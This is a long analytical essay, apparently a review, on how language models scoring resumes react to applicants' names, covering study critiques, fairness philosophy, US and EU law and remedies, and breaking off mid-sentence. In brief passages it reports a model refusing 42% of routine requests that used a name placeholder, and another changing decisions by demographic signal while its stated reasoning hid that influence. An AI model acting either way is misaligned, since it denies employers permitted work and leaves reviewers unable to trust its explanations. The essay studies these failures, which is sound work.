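|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole resume | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Whole resume | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

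Judging the fourth sentence alone, instead of the resume, doubled the score range when Gemma was the judge but raised it by only 40% with GPT-4o-mini. Large disagreements became about two and a half times as common with either judge. Nghiem and colleagues, however, write that the range roughly doubled and the share of large disagreements tripled.

They also place the full summary between the other two conditions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the full summary gave a smaller average range and fewer flips than the resume. Replacing the resume with a full summary therefore made decisions slightly less sensitive to names with GPT-4o-mini and slightly more sensitive with the other judge. This comparison matters more in practice than the one between the resume and the one-sentence summary, since an employer is unlikely to judge an applicant on one sentence.

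A flip rate of 4.4% could still mean that the name changes the decision for about 8% to 18% of applicants. The share would be about 18% if every affected applicant had a different outcome under just one of the eight names, and about 8% if the eight decisions always split four against four.

The study's flip rates of roughly 5% to 10% are not comparable to the 50% difference in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, although the study compares them and describes its own figures as smaller. The 50% is a relative difference, equal to a gap of 3.2 percentage points in one direction. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, including those that would have happened without a change of name.

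### Average differences between name groups

When the judges read whole resumes, some name groups scored higher on average than others. GPT-4o-mini gave Black women and Hispanic women an average fit score of 5.66 and White men 5.50. White women, whose names the models had preferred in the earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues, averaged 5.55, in the lower half of the groups. The largest gap between two groups was 0.17 points when GPT-4o-mini read whole resumes, 0.04 when it read only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, and 0.02 when it read the full summaries.

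The simplest explanation for this fall is that the summaries left out the name, so any bias the judge had in favor of Black or Hispanic women's names could not affect its scores. Deleting the names from the resumes might have produced the same improvement.

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the fourth sentence eliminates directional bias. They write that when GPT-4o-mini judged this sentence, no test for differences between name groups was significant, with every p-value above 0.50. This is correct for the sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote. But the main results use sentences that Gemma wrote, and when GPT-4o-mini judged those, the differences were significant for competence and agency, though not for fit. When Gemma judged its own sentences, the differences were significant on all three measures. When the judges read the full summary, the differences were not significant for either judge.

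All these results come from Kruskal–Wallis tests, which do not use the matching. The published score ranges imply that a matched comparison of two name groups would have a standard error of about 0.01 points. A gap of 0.04 points would then be hard to attribute to chance, although it is the largest of 28 gaps and many of the matched sets share a resume. A matched test might find some directional bias in the fourth sentence, but a 0.04-point bias on a ten-point scale would be far too small to explain why one applicant in seven had scores at least 2 points apart.

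The researchers also looked for directional bias among the roughly 10% of matched sets whose agency scores varied most. No group was the highest or lowest scorer significantly more often than the others. Gemma's summaries had 446 such sets, so each group would be expected to score lowest about 56 times, and one group would have had to do so about 82 times for the test to detect it. The counts were much more even than that, but many scores were tied, and breaking ties at random makes the counts look more even.

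### How wording affects the scores

The simulation gives good evidence that the wording of a summary changes its score. In the sets where the agency of the fourth sentence varied most, GPT-4o-mini's fit scores for Gemma's full summaries had an average range of 0.85 points, compared with 0.43 in the remaining sets. The range was 2 points or more in 15.2% of the high-variation sets and 5.1% of the others. When GPT-4o-mini scored the resumes instead, the two groups had almost equal ranges (0.53 and 0.54), so the resumes in the high-variation sets were not harder to score consistently.

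A further analysis compared pairs of names. If two fourth sentences differed by 0.5 in agency, their fit scores differed by an additional 0.7 points on average with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an additional 1.2 points with Gemma. Differences in agency and subjectivity together accounted for 9% of the variation in the fit score gap with GPT-4o-mini and 17% with Gemma. Sentences with the same agency and subjectivity scores still differed in fit score by about 0.2 points on average, possibly because of other differences in wording or inconsistency in the judges.

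Nghiem and colleagues interpret the full-summary results as anchoring, meaning that the opinion in the fourth sentence influences how the judge weighs the facts in the other three. Another explanation is that the first three sentences varied too. A model writes its summary from beginning to end, so a different word in the first sentence can change everything after it, and a set of summaries with very different fourth sentences probably has different earlier ones too. Attaching each of the eight fourth sentences to the same first three would distinguish between the two explanations.

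The study reports no reruns of the judges, so it is unclear how much their scores would vary for an unchanged text. GPT-4o-mini gave at least two different fit scores in 40% of the sets of eight full summaries. Adding one point at random to 6% of its scores would be enough to create disagreement in 39% of sets, even if all eight summaries in each set were identical. Random one-point errors would be a much weaker explanation for ranges of 2 points or more, or for scores varying more when the wording varied more.

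The researchers repeated the simulation with summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, and the results raise more doubt about the role of names. For that model, changing the name altered the agency of the fourth sentence hardly more than a rerun did. If names were the main cause of the score ranges, GPT-4o-mini's summaries should have produced much smaller ranges than Gemma's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ranges for GPT-4o-mini's summaries were slightly larger, at 0.80 points for the fourth sentence and 0.58 for the full summary, compared with 0.74 and 0.47 for Gemma's. Eight GPT-4o-mini summaries written under a single name would therefore probably have produced most of the same range.

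### Most of the affected resumes also changed on a rerun

Another table in the study shows how often the same resumes had unstable scores both across names and across reruns. Nghiem and colleagues flagged a matched set for names if the scores for any of its 28 pairs of names differed by more than the tail cutoff. They flagged it for reruns if the score for any of its eight names changed by more than that cutoff between its two runs. The figures below are for agency.

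| Model | Sets flagged for names | Sets flagged for reruns | Share of sets flagged for names that were also flagged for reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 21% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29% | 21% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 21% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 21% | 82% |

For subjectivity, the overlap was between 82% and 88%, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the two kinds of instability were unrelated. The rounded figures imply that almost every set flagged for reruns was also flagged for names.

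The most natural reading is that some combinations of resume and job are hard for a model to summarise consistently, so almost anything can change the result. The study's analysis supports this, as large changes tended to be more common for applicants who had held more jobs, and less common when the resume was longer or the applicant's last job was closer to the one advertised. A model can explain in many plausible ways why a long and varied career suits a loosely related job.

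The table is not a fair measure of how much names add, because a set has 28 chances to be flagged for names but only eight to be flagged for reruns. The same problem makes a range over eight scores larger than a range over two. In the table, GPT-4o-mini has an excess of 8 percentage points although its across/within ratio is close to 1, while Gemma has the highest ratio but an excess of only 5 points. Between 5% and 8% of sets were flagged for names alone, and GPT-4o-mini had the most. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of pairs, such as four pairs of names with no name in common and four reruns.

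The existing data would allow a better test. Each name was run with two seeds, so Kline and Walters's method, which multiplies two measurements of the same gap, could estimate how much of the score difference between two names reappears under the second seed.

Reruns would also help to explain isolated gaps in other studies. In the test by Roy and colleagues, DeepSeek scored a surgeon's resume at 30 under one surname and 70 under another. The resume's baseline score was 72, so the 30 was the unusual result, and that version is the one most worth rerunning.

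### Different demographics or just different names

For Gemma, Llama and Qwen, large changes were clearly more common between names than between reruns, so the name affects what these models write. It is much less clear that race or gender is the reason. Each matched set contains only one name per name group, so the researchers could not compare two names from the same group, such as two White men's names, on the same resume. Without this placebo edit, they cannot separate an effect of the group from an effect of changing the name at all.

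The placebo could well have changed the conclusion. In the ranking tests by Seshadri and colleagues, names from the same group caused about as much change as names from other groups. Embedding models may react differently from models that write summaries, but names can evidently have a large effect with little or no additional effect of race or gender.

The study also used only one surname per racial group, so any difference between the Asian and Hispanic groups may be a difference between Yang and Vazquez. Pairs involving Asian and Hispanic names were often among those with the highest ratios, and the ranking of pairs was stable across cutoffs, but a model that reacted only to those two surnames would produce the same pattern. Nghiem and colleagues recommend testing other surnames. They also chose first names and surnames separately, which can pair a first name from one Asian ethnicity with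 a surname from another. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using real full names.

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether differences in name length could instead explain the large changes. They compared 3.2 million pairs of summaries and found that the difference in the number of characters had no effect. This rules out length, but the amount of text that changes could still matter. For example, Schwartz is only one letter longer than Vazquez, yet replacing one with the other changes almost the whole surname.

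In the same analysis, the odds of a large change were between 1% and 30% lower when two names signalled the same race than when they differed in both race and gender. This may be an effect of race, but two names from the same racial group also share a surname, so only the first name changes. The gender comparison avoids this problem because it uses pairs that differ in race, so the first name and surname both change in every pair. Among these pairs, the odds of a large change were up to 6% lower when the names signalled the same gender. This may be a small effect of gender, although names of the same gender may also be spelled more alike.

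Some independent evidence suggests that the shared surnames are not the whole explanation. Seshadri and colleagues gave every applicant the same surname, and most of their models still summarised resumes differently for Black and White first names. They tested for average differences between groups, so their result supports a modest directional effect of race, or of something else that differs between the two sets of names, such as rarity. It does not explain the large changes in both directions that Nghiem and colleagues found.

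This limits what the results show about counterfactual fairness. Nghiem and colleagues say that the changes violate Kusner and colleagues' definition because only the racially associated name differed. But if the protected attribute is the name group that the tester assigned, that definition (Definition 5) compares the distribution of results across the names in one group with the distribution across the names in another. A model that reacted differently to every name, regardless of group, could produce the same distribution for both groups and satisfy the definition, while still treating the same resume differently under two particular names. Testing several names per group on each resume, with repeated runs for each name, would show whether the models react to the group or to individual names.

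### Human readers, real resumes and newer models

No recruiters took part in the study, so the hiring results apply only when one LLM scores another's summaries. A person might not notice the difference between two sentences that the agency classifier scored at 0.92 and 0.04, or might care more about the job titles. Nghiem and colleagues say that useful human ratings would have required hiring professionals. Seshadri and colleagues asked HR staff which of two summaries they preferred, and concluded that features such as reading ease and positive wording were good proxies for those preferences. They checked subjectivity but not agency, which was more strongly linked to hiring scores in Nghiem and colleagues' simulation.

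The results may also not hold for current models. Gemma-4-31B, a newer and larger relative of the model with the highest ratios here, had the fewest discordant pairs of the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested. They tested yes/no decisions on short profiles, so their result does not show that the newer model also writes more consistent summaries.

Nghiem and colleagues argue that their figures are probably a lower limit on the bias in real hiring, because their resumes lack the differences in writing style and background that can accompany race or gender in real ones. Those differences could increase a model's total bias, but swapping the name on a real resume would not change them. Real resumes also tend to include details that artificial ones lack, such as achievements and employers' names. In this study, longer resumes usually had fewer large score changes, so names might have less influence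 on a detailed real resume than on these short lists of standard tasks.

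## Whether undirected instability is unfair or unlawful

The case for calling symmetric instability unfair is short:

1. An applicant's score depended on the name on the resume.
2. The name has nothing to do with how well the applicant would do the job.
3. The applicant was therefore wronged, even if no name group lost on average.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that an employer wrongs an applicant whenever something irrelevant to the job decides the result. Some philosophers reject that premise, and US law lets private employers turn applicants down for most reasons unrelated to the job.

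### What the name did to the score

It is often hard to tell whether a particular applicant failed because of a name, since resumes that score differently under another name often also score differently when rerun under the same name. Suppose an evaluator passes an applicant in 60% of runs under one name and 40% under another. Out of 100 runs, 60 fail under the less favoured name and 40 under the other, so the less favoured name accounts for at least 20 of the 60 failures. It may account for more if it also turned some failures into passes. Nobody can tell which failures the name caused, but the applicant's chance of passing still depended on it.

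Few people would dispute that names are irrelevant to merit, but irrelevance is not what makes racial discrimination wrong. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman point out that race sometimes correlates with traits an employer wants, so using it can serve the employer's interests. They hold that an employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her minority race still wrongs her.

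It therefore matters what the model reacted to. Suppose an evaluator marks down Black names for software jobs and marks them up by the same amount for teaching jobs. Its average gap could be zero, but it has scored each of those applicants partly by race. Another evaluator might score Todd below Brad on the same resume, although both names signal a White man. That looks more like Kohler-Hausmann's employer who dislikes freckles. Both evaluators are symmetrically unstable, but comparing names from the same group would help tell them apart, which matters for both the moral and the statistical question.

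### Whether arbitrary decisions wrong anyone

If the model reacts to names without regard to race or gender, the remaining complaint is that its decision was arbitrary. Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it affects.

They consider several meanings of "arbitrary", such as unpredictable, bound by no rule, or unreasonable. They find it most plausible that a selection method is arbitrary when the evidence suggests it serves the employer's aims badly. A mistake about one applicant does not make a method arbitrary in this sense, because every method makes some mistakes. The applicant has to show that the employer could have used a better one. But that is a complaint that the employer pursued its own interests inefficiently, and employers don't owe applicants efficiency. On this view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces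 wrongs nobody, though the practice may be foolish.

A natural objection is that employers should treat like cases alike, and two copies of one resume are as alike as cases can be. Creel and Hellman answer that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. If the purpose is to find good workers, a tool that treats equally good workers differently is just a worse tool, so the applicant's complaint is again about inefficiency.

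Creel and Hellman allow an exception when an employer has promised to use certain criteria or has led applicants to rely on them. This could cover much of hiring, because most job postings list the qualifications the employer wants, and people spend hours on applications believing those qualifications will count. Creel and Hellman doubt that a posting usually binds the employer. They describe an employer who interviews three strong candidates, realises that the job needs something else and hires a fourth person. But that employer had a reason to change the criteria, while an employer whose software reacts to names still wants the qualifications it advertised and is failing to look for them. If this wrongs applicants, though, the wrong is that the employer misled them, so an employer that announced no criteria would not commit it.

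The applicant could also complain that the score was too low for the resume, without comparing it to anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes such non-comparative complaints in the debate, whether or not they are strictly about fairness. They do not require that any group was disadvantaged. But a name swap alone cannot support one, because a difference between two scores does not show which score the resume deserved.

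### When the same person loses everywhere

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when the same people are shut out of many opportunities. Someone whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same software, or software trained on the same data, they will reject the applicant for the same silly reason. Their example is a model trained on data in which the few graduates of Williams College happened to be rated badly. Every employer that used it would turn away Williams graduates.

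In their account, the wrong is the loss of opportunity, which limits a person's freedom and standing whether or not that person belongs to a protected group. A loss on this scale needs a justification. Arbitrariness matters only indirectly, because there is no justification for a loss caused by an arbitrary tool. Even if the tool is accurate, helping a company pursue its own aims may not be a good enough reason to shut someone out of most of the labour market.

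Nghiem and colleagues cite this article for a broader claim. They describe their finding as algorithmic arbitrariness, in which systematic arbitrary exclusion is harmful whatever its direction, and they write that arbitrary variation linked to a protected attribute undermines the legitimacy of the procedure. They are right that Creel and Hellman's argument does not require one group to lose more than another. But in that argument, exclusion is "systematic" when the same person loses in many places. Nghiem and colleagues measured how often a model treated versions of one resume differently, not whether an applicant who did badly with one model or posting also did badly with others. Creel and Hellman also base their objection on lost opportunities rather than the legitimacy of the procedure.

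A simple calculation shows how much repetition matters. Suppose an applicant is qualified for jobs at ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects qualified applicants with probability 0.1.

| | Errors independent at each employer | Same fixed error at every employer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants rejected at least once | 65% | 10% |
| Applicants rejected by all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

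Both columns contain the same number of errors, but many applicants lose one interview each when the errors are independent, while a tenth of them lose every interview when the error is fixed.

The results in the right-hand column require a shared model whose error recurs each time it scores the applicant. If ten employers use one model whose errors come from random sampling, each employer gets a separate draw, so the errors are independent. Setting the temperature to zero makes scores easier to reproduce, but it can also cause an error that would have varied between runs to repeat. Even if a name's effect on the score is repeatable for a given job, it may vary between jobs, so an applicant could lose points at one employer and gain them at the next. Nghiem and colleagues paired each resume text with three postings, so their data could show whether the same names scored badly with all three.

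### How often ten models agree

Models from different companies often agree, so employers may not avoid the problem by using different models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten developers. It compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and give better answers.

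The researchers built 760 comparisons across 76 occupations. In each, a model saw a vacancy and two candidate profiles and chose one candidate to call back. The researchers made eight versions of one of the profiles, using names to signal race and gender and a graduation date to signal age. They ran each version 20 times, switching the order of the candidates halfway through. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate in fewer than half the runs.

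If each model had rejected half the candidates independently, about 1% would have met this definition. The actual share was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. Measures of how well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. Race, gender and age together explained about 1.5% in both.

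Exclusion also became more unequal after post-training. It ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% across the eight demographic groups for base models, and from 12.2% to 21.7% for post-trained ones. Age accounted for most of the gap. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates on average and 14.5% of younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, but the shifts for race and gender were less consistent.

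These figures support Creel and Hellman's prediction that separately built systems will tend to reject the same people, but they do not show that 17.3% of candidates were treated wrongly. Every model compared the same two candidates for the same vacancy, so one of them had to lose. A real applicant would face different rivals at each employer and might beat some of them. Bone and colleagues also used short structured profiles instead of full resumes.

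The study is more about directional bias than symmetric instability, since the age penalty mostly goes in one direction. Its closest evidence on instability measures whether two models react alike to demographic changes in the same profile. After post-training, the average correlation between models' reactions rose by 0.09, while their agreement on everything else rose by 0.38. Different models may therefore share some reactions to names, but their shared reaction to age could account for much of the 0.09 rise.

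### Lotteries and names

Some people would defend instability by comparing it to a lottery. If 50 applicants are about equally good and an employer can interview only ten, drawing lots is a respectable way to choose. Creel and Hellman note that people often regard lotteries as models of fair procedure, and that an employer who uses one has an intelligible reason.

Creel and Hellman also recommend randomness as a remedy for repeated exclusion. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. The models are equally accurate, but if every employer uses the first, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models that perform well and picking one at random for each decision, so that Juan and Alice both get chances. On this view, some variation between runs is useful, and a perfectly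 repeatable model may be worse for the people it misjudges.

Names are a poor basis for a lottery. A fair lottery gives everyone the same chance and draws again for each prize, but applicants use the same name on every application. The employer has usually not decided to hold a lottery, and applicants think their qualifications are being compared. Names also signal race and gender, which should not be the basis of a draw even if the winners turned out to be evenly divided among groups.

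A defender could reply that nobody knows in advance which names a model will score higher for which job, so every applicant starts with the same chance of benefiting. This argument has some force if the effect of a name varies unpredictably from job to job, because each application then gives the applicant something close to a new chance. It is much weaker if the effect is stable, because the same name then helps or hurts the applicant with every employer that uses the model.

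The defence also covers only candidates who are close in merit. Creel and Hellman would choose at random only among models that meet a standard of performance. A change of name that moves an applicant past others with nearly equal scores resembles a tie-break, but one that moves a weak applicant past a much stronger one does not. An audit that reports only the flip rate does not distinguish these cases.

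### Disparate impact

US federal law recognises disparate impact as one of two main kinds of employment discrimination. It covers practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group more than others, and it does not require proof of intent. Under Title VII, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business.

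A claim based on symmetric instability fails at the first step because the instability produces no disparity. Gao and colleagues found many discordant pairs for GPT-5.4-mini, but the pairs nearly cancelled out, so they would give a plaintiff almost no evidence of disparity. Some auditors also require a disparity in their definition of bias. Yashwant and colleagues, for example, look for shifts that disadvantage a specific group rather than shifts that affect all candidates symmetrically.

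Instability could still lead to a disparate impact claim if it were greater for one group, because selection rates could differ at a high or low cutoff even if average scores were equal. An employer would then struggle to defend the practice, since reacting to names does not help identify better workers.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this area. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* report that an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. The order did not repeal the statutes, and applicants can still sue.

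### "But for the name"

The other kind of claim, disparate treatment (intentional discrimination), does not require a group pattern. Title VII protects "any individual", and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court described the basic causal test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The Court also rejected the idea that harms in opposite directions cancel out. In its example, an employer that fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine is liable to both, even though it has treated the sexes about equally.

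An evaluator that penalises Black names on some resumes and White names on others looks much like that employer. In principle, a rejected applicant could have a claim even if an audit found an impact ratio of exactly 1. However, showing that the applicant would have passed but for the name is not enough to establish that claim, for several reasons.

Title VII prohibits discrimination based on race or sex but not on names themselves, so the applicant has to connect the name to the trait. That connection is weak if swapping in another name from the same group would have changed the score just as much.

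The applicant must also prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count. An employer that buys screening software may not know that it reacts to names. A court might attribute the software's use of race to the employer, or it might find that an employer unaware of the reaction did not intend to discriminate. The employer's position would be much harder to defend if it kept using the software after an audit revealed the problem.

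Chance also makes it hard to prove that the name caused a rejection. In the earlier example, the name accounted for at least a third of the failures, which falls short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Under Title VII, an applicant can instead show that race was a motivating factor, which is easier, but the employer avoids damages if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway. Either way, the applicant needs repeated runs of the employer's model on the actual resume and posting. Applicants rarely have access to the model before suing, and many don't know that software scored them.

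### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, is the most prominent American lawsuit over screening software. Workday supplies human resources software to employers, and Derek Mobley and other applicants say its tools discriminated against them. Their case shows how much such litigation depends on group patterns.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that after two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley's remaining federal claims were for disparate impact by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the critical issue as whether the system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Evidence common to the group could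 settle that, despite differences between applicants and employers. Victims of symmetric instability would have trouble proving a shared disadvantage, because some would have lost because of a Black name and others because of a White one.

Lin has since rejected several of Workday's arguments. In March 2026, the judge held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

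In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, holding that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants. Another surviving claim alleges that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". A name swap could test part of that statement but not the disability claim, because changing the name leaves any employment gap on the resume.

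The age group now has more than 15,000 members, and on November 10, 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people at all. It says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The court will hear these arguments on March 9, 2027. However it rules, they show how much a plaintiff must prove before a model's behaviour matters. Someone with a claim about a single name would have to prove that the model scored the resume, that the name changed the score and that the score kept them from getting the job.

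### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools each year and to publish a summary. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that give scores, the ratios use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

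An audit of this kind compares different people and does not require name swaps, so it would not detect symmetric instability. Instability can also improve the audit result. Suppose a tool selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, for an impact ratio of 0.67. If random errors reverse a fifth of all decisions, the rates become 38% and 32%, and the ratio rises to 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the tool has become less reliable.

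An employer risks a penalty if it skips the audit, but publishing a good ratio from an unstable model satisfies the requirement. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day and says the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An applicant still needs a discrimination claim for this law to help.

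### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating instability itself. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, to perform consistently, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. These requirements apply even if no group does worse than another. A regulator could reasonably treat large score changes after a name swap, or between repeated runs on the same resume, as evidence of poor robustness. But the Act sets no limit on how much a score may vary. The duty falls on the system's provider, and a breach does not by itself entitle a rejected applicant to compensation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, which could help an applicant find out that a model was involved but would probably not reveal the effect of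 a name.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems, so the start date for providers depends on that amendment.

EU discrimination law is older and gives individuals a more direct claim. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, which a name swap provides. The claim requires neither a group pattern nor proof of intent, but an applicant would still have to show that the model reacted to the ethnicity the name suggests and not just to an unfamiliar string of letters.

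## What reduces sensitivity to names

Regardless of what the law requires, an employer may want scores that do not depend on the applicant's name. Some remedies target the effect of the name, while others only reduce how much scores vary when the model scores the same resume again. Reducing this variation can leave the effect of the name unchanged, or even make it matter more.

### Removing the name

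Hiding the name from the model makes all the resumes in a matched set identical, so the model passes a name-swap test by construction. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tried this with five LLMs and 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. With the names visible, resumes with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. They then used software to replace each name with a placeholder, which removed 0.135 points of a 0.139-point gap in the four models they could compare.

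Only the name differed between versions, so the gap had to disappear once the names were removed. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models get their information about gender mainly from the name, but the result does not show how much gender information the rest of a real resume contains. Even at temperature zero, rerunning the model on identical texts produced different scores in 17% of comparisons.

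The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of requests containing the placeholder, and the researchers attribute these refusals to its safety filter. Employers who remove names therefore need to check that the model still handles the edited resumes normally.

Telling the models to ignore names and gender is easier, but in this study it reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. All five models still favoured women's names.

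Neither approach removes other signals. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a Singapore study, found that LLMs could infer ethnicity and gender from the languages, activities and hobbies on resumes without names, and that their decisions differed accordingly.

### Averaging reruns and making the output repeatable

Averaging several runs of the same resume reduces random variation but doesn't change the model's typical response to the name. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of K independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√K, so averaging 16 runs reduces a standard deviation of 4 points to 1.

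Near a cutoff, this can make the name matter more. Suppose an applicant's scores average 1 point above the cutoff under one name and 1 point below it under another, with a standard deviation of 4 points under each name.

| Score used | Passes under first name | Passes under second name |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 60% | 40% |
| Average of 16 runs | 84% | 16% |

Averaging has made the decision more consistent under each name but has widened the gap between the names from 20 percentage points to 68. Applicants whose scores average well above the cutoff under both names do benefit, because a single bad run can no longer reject them.

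Repeatable decoding, which makes the model give the same output every time, removes only the variation between reruns. It can turn a slight preference for one name into a full-point difference in score. Suppose a model gives a resume a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6 under one name, and the reverse under another. Averaged over many sampled runs, the scores would be 6.55 and 6.45. If the software always picks the most probable score, the applicant gets a 7 under the first name and a 6 under the second every time.

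### Averaging over a panel of names

A more thorough remedy is to score every resume under the same fixed panel of names and use the average. For a resume with contents r and a panel of k names, the score is

(1/k) × [f(n₁, r) + f(n₂, r) + … + f(nₖ, r)].

The applicant's own name does not appear in the formula, so changing it cannot affect the result. Here is an example with two resumes and a panel of four names:

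| | Name 1 | Name 2 | Name 3 | Name 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume A | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Resume B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Suppose the applicant with resume A has name 3 and the applicant with resume B has name 1. Under their own names, resume A scores 5 and resume B scores 6, so resume B ranks higher. Under the panel, resume A ranks higher whatever the applicants are called. If the employer added a fifth score using each applicant's own name, a fifth of that name's effect would return.

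Averaging a resume's scores across eight names takes as many model calls as averaging eight reruns with one name, and it reduces random variation by the same amount. The eight names are the better use of those calls because they also average out differences in score caused by the name.

The closest published method comes from Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, who average a model's predictions over both values of a protected attribute:

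½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)].

Averaging was tested on three standard datasets about income, reoffending and credit, using conventional classifiers rather than LLMs. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original, but the gap between groups in positive predictions fell by 38% at most. The gap provably disappears under certain assumptions, which evidently did not hold here. Averaging removes the direct use of the attribute but not the influence of other features related to it.

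*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that weights each prediction by the probability of the corresponding attribute value. An employer could similarly give common names more weight, as long as the weights were the same for every applicant.

A panel of names has the same limitation as name removal, because the rest of the resume stays visible. It can also create contradictions between the name and the rest of the resume. Deleting the name takes less compute and avoids these contradictions, so a panel makes most sense for a model that handles missing names badly.

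### Rerunning resumes to find unstable cases

Nghiem and colleagues propose that employers run each resume twice under the same name and send it to a human reviewer if the results differ too much. Employers would not need to know anyone's race or gender. They argue that one pair of runs would flag about three-quarters of the high-risk cases, because most matched sets with large differences between names also had large differences between reruns.

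That figure depends on rerunning all eight versions, so it is too optimistic for an employer who reruns only the applicant's own. With the study's cutoff, rerunning one version per applicant would flag about 5% of applicants, while more than a quarter of sets had a large difference in agency between names. Even if every flag fell on one of those sets, the triage would catch fewer than one in five of them. A lower cutoff would catch more, but people would have more resumes to review.

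Triage would also miss resumes whose scores are stable across reruns but change with the name, which are the cases where the name is most clearly responsible. These made up 12% to 28% of the sets with large name differences, even when the researchers used all eight versions. A model that gives every resume with a certain kind of name the same penalty would never trigger a flag. Neither would Laya, a decision model whose outputs are repeatable but sensitive to edits.

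The employer could make the second run under a different name. The difference between the two scores would then include both rerun variation and any effect of the name, without requiring an extra run. The person who reviews the flagged resumes should not see the name, since human employers react to names too.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Each layer of an LLM represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Some researchers try to find the pattern in these numbers that corresponds to race or gender and neutralise it while the model runs.

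Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real information technology resumes with names that signalled Black or White men or women, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With simple prompts, the four open models they tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

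The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the largest gap in any model was about 12. All the gaps favoured Black candidates or women. Reading the models' explanations did not help detect the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 resumes when the demographic signal changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

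Their remedy, affine concept editing, works as follows at each layer:

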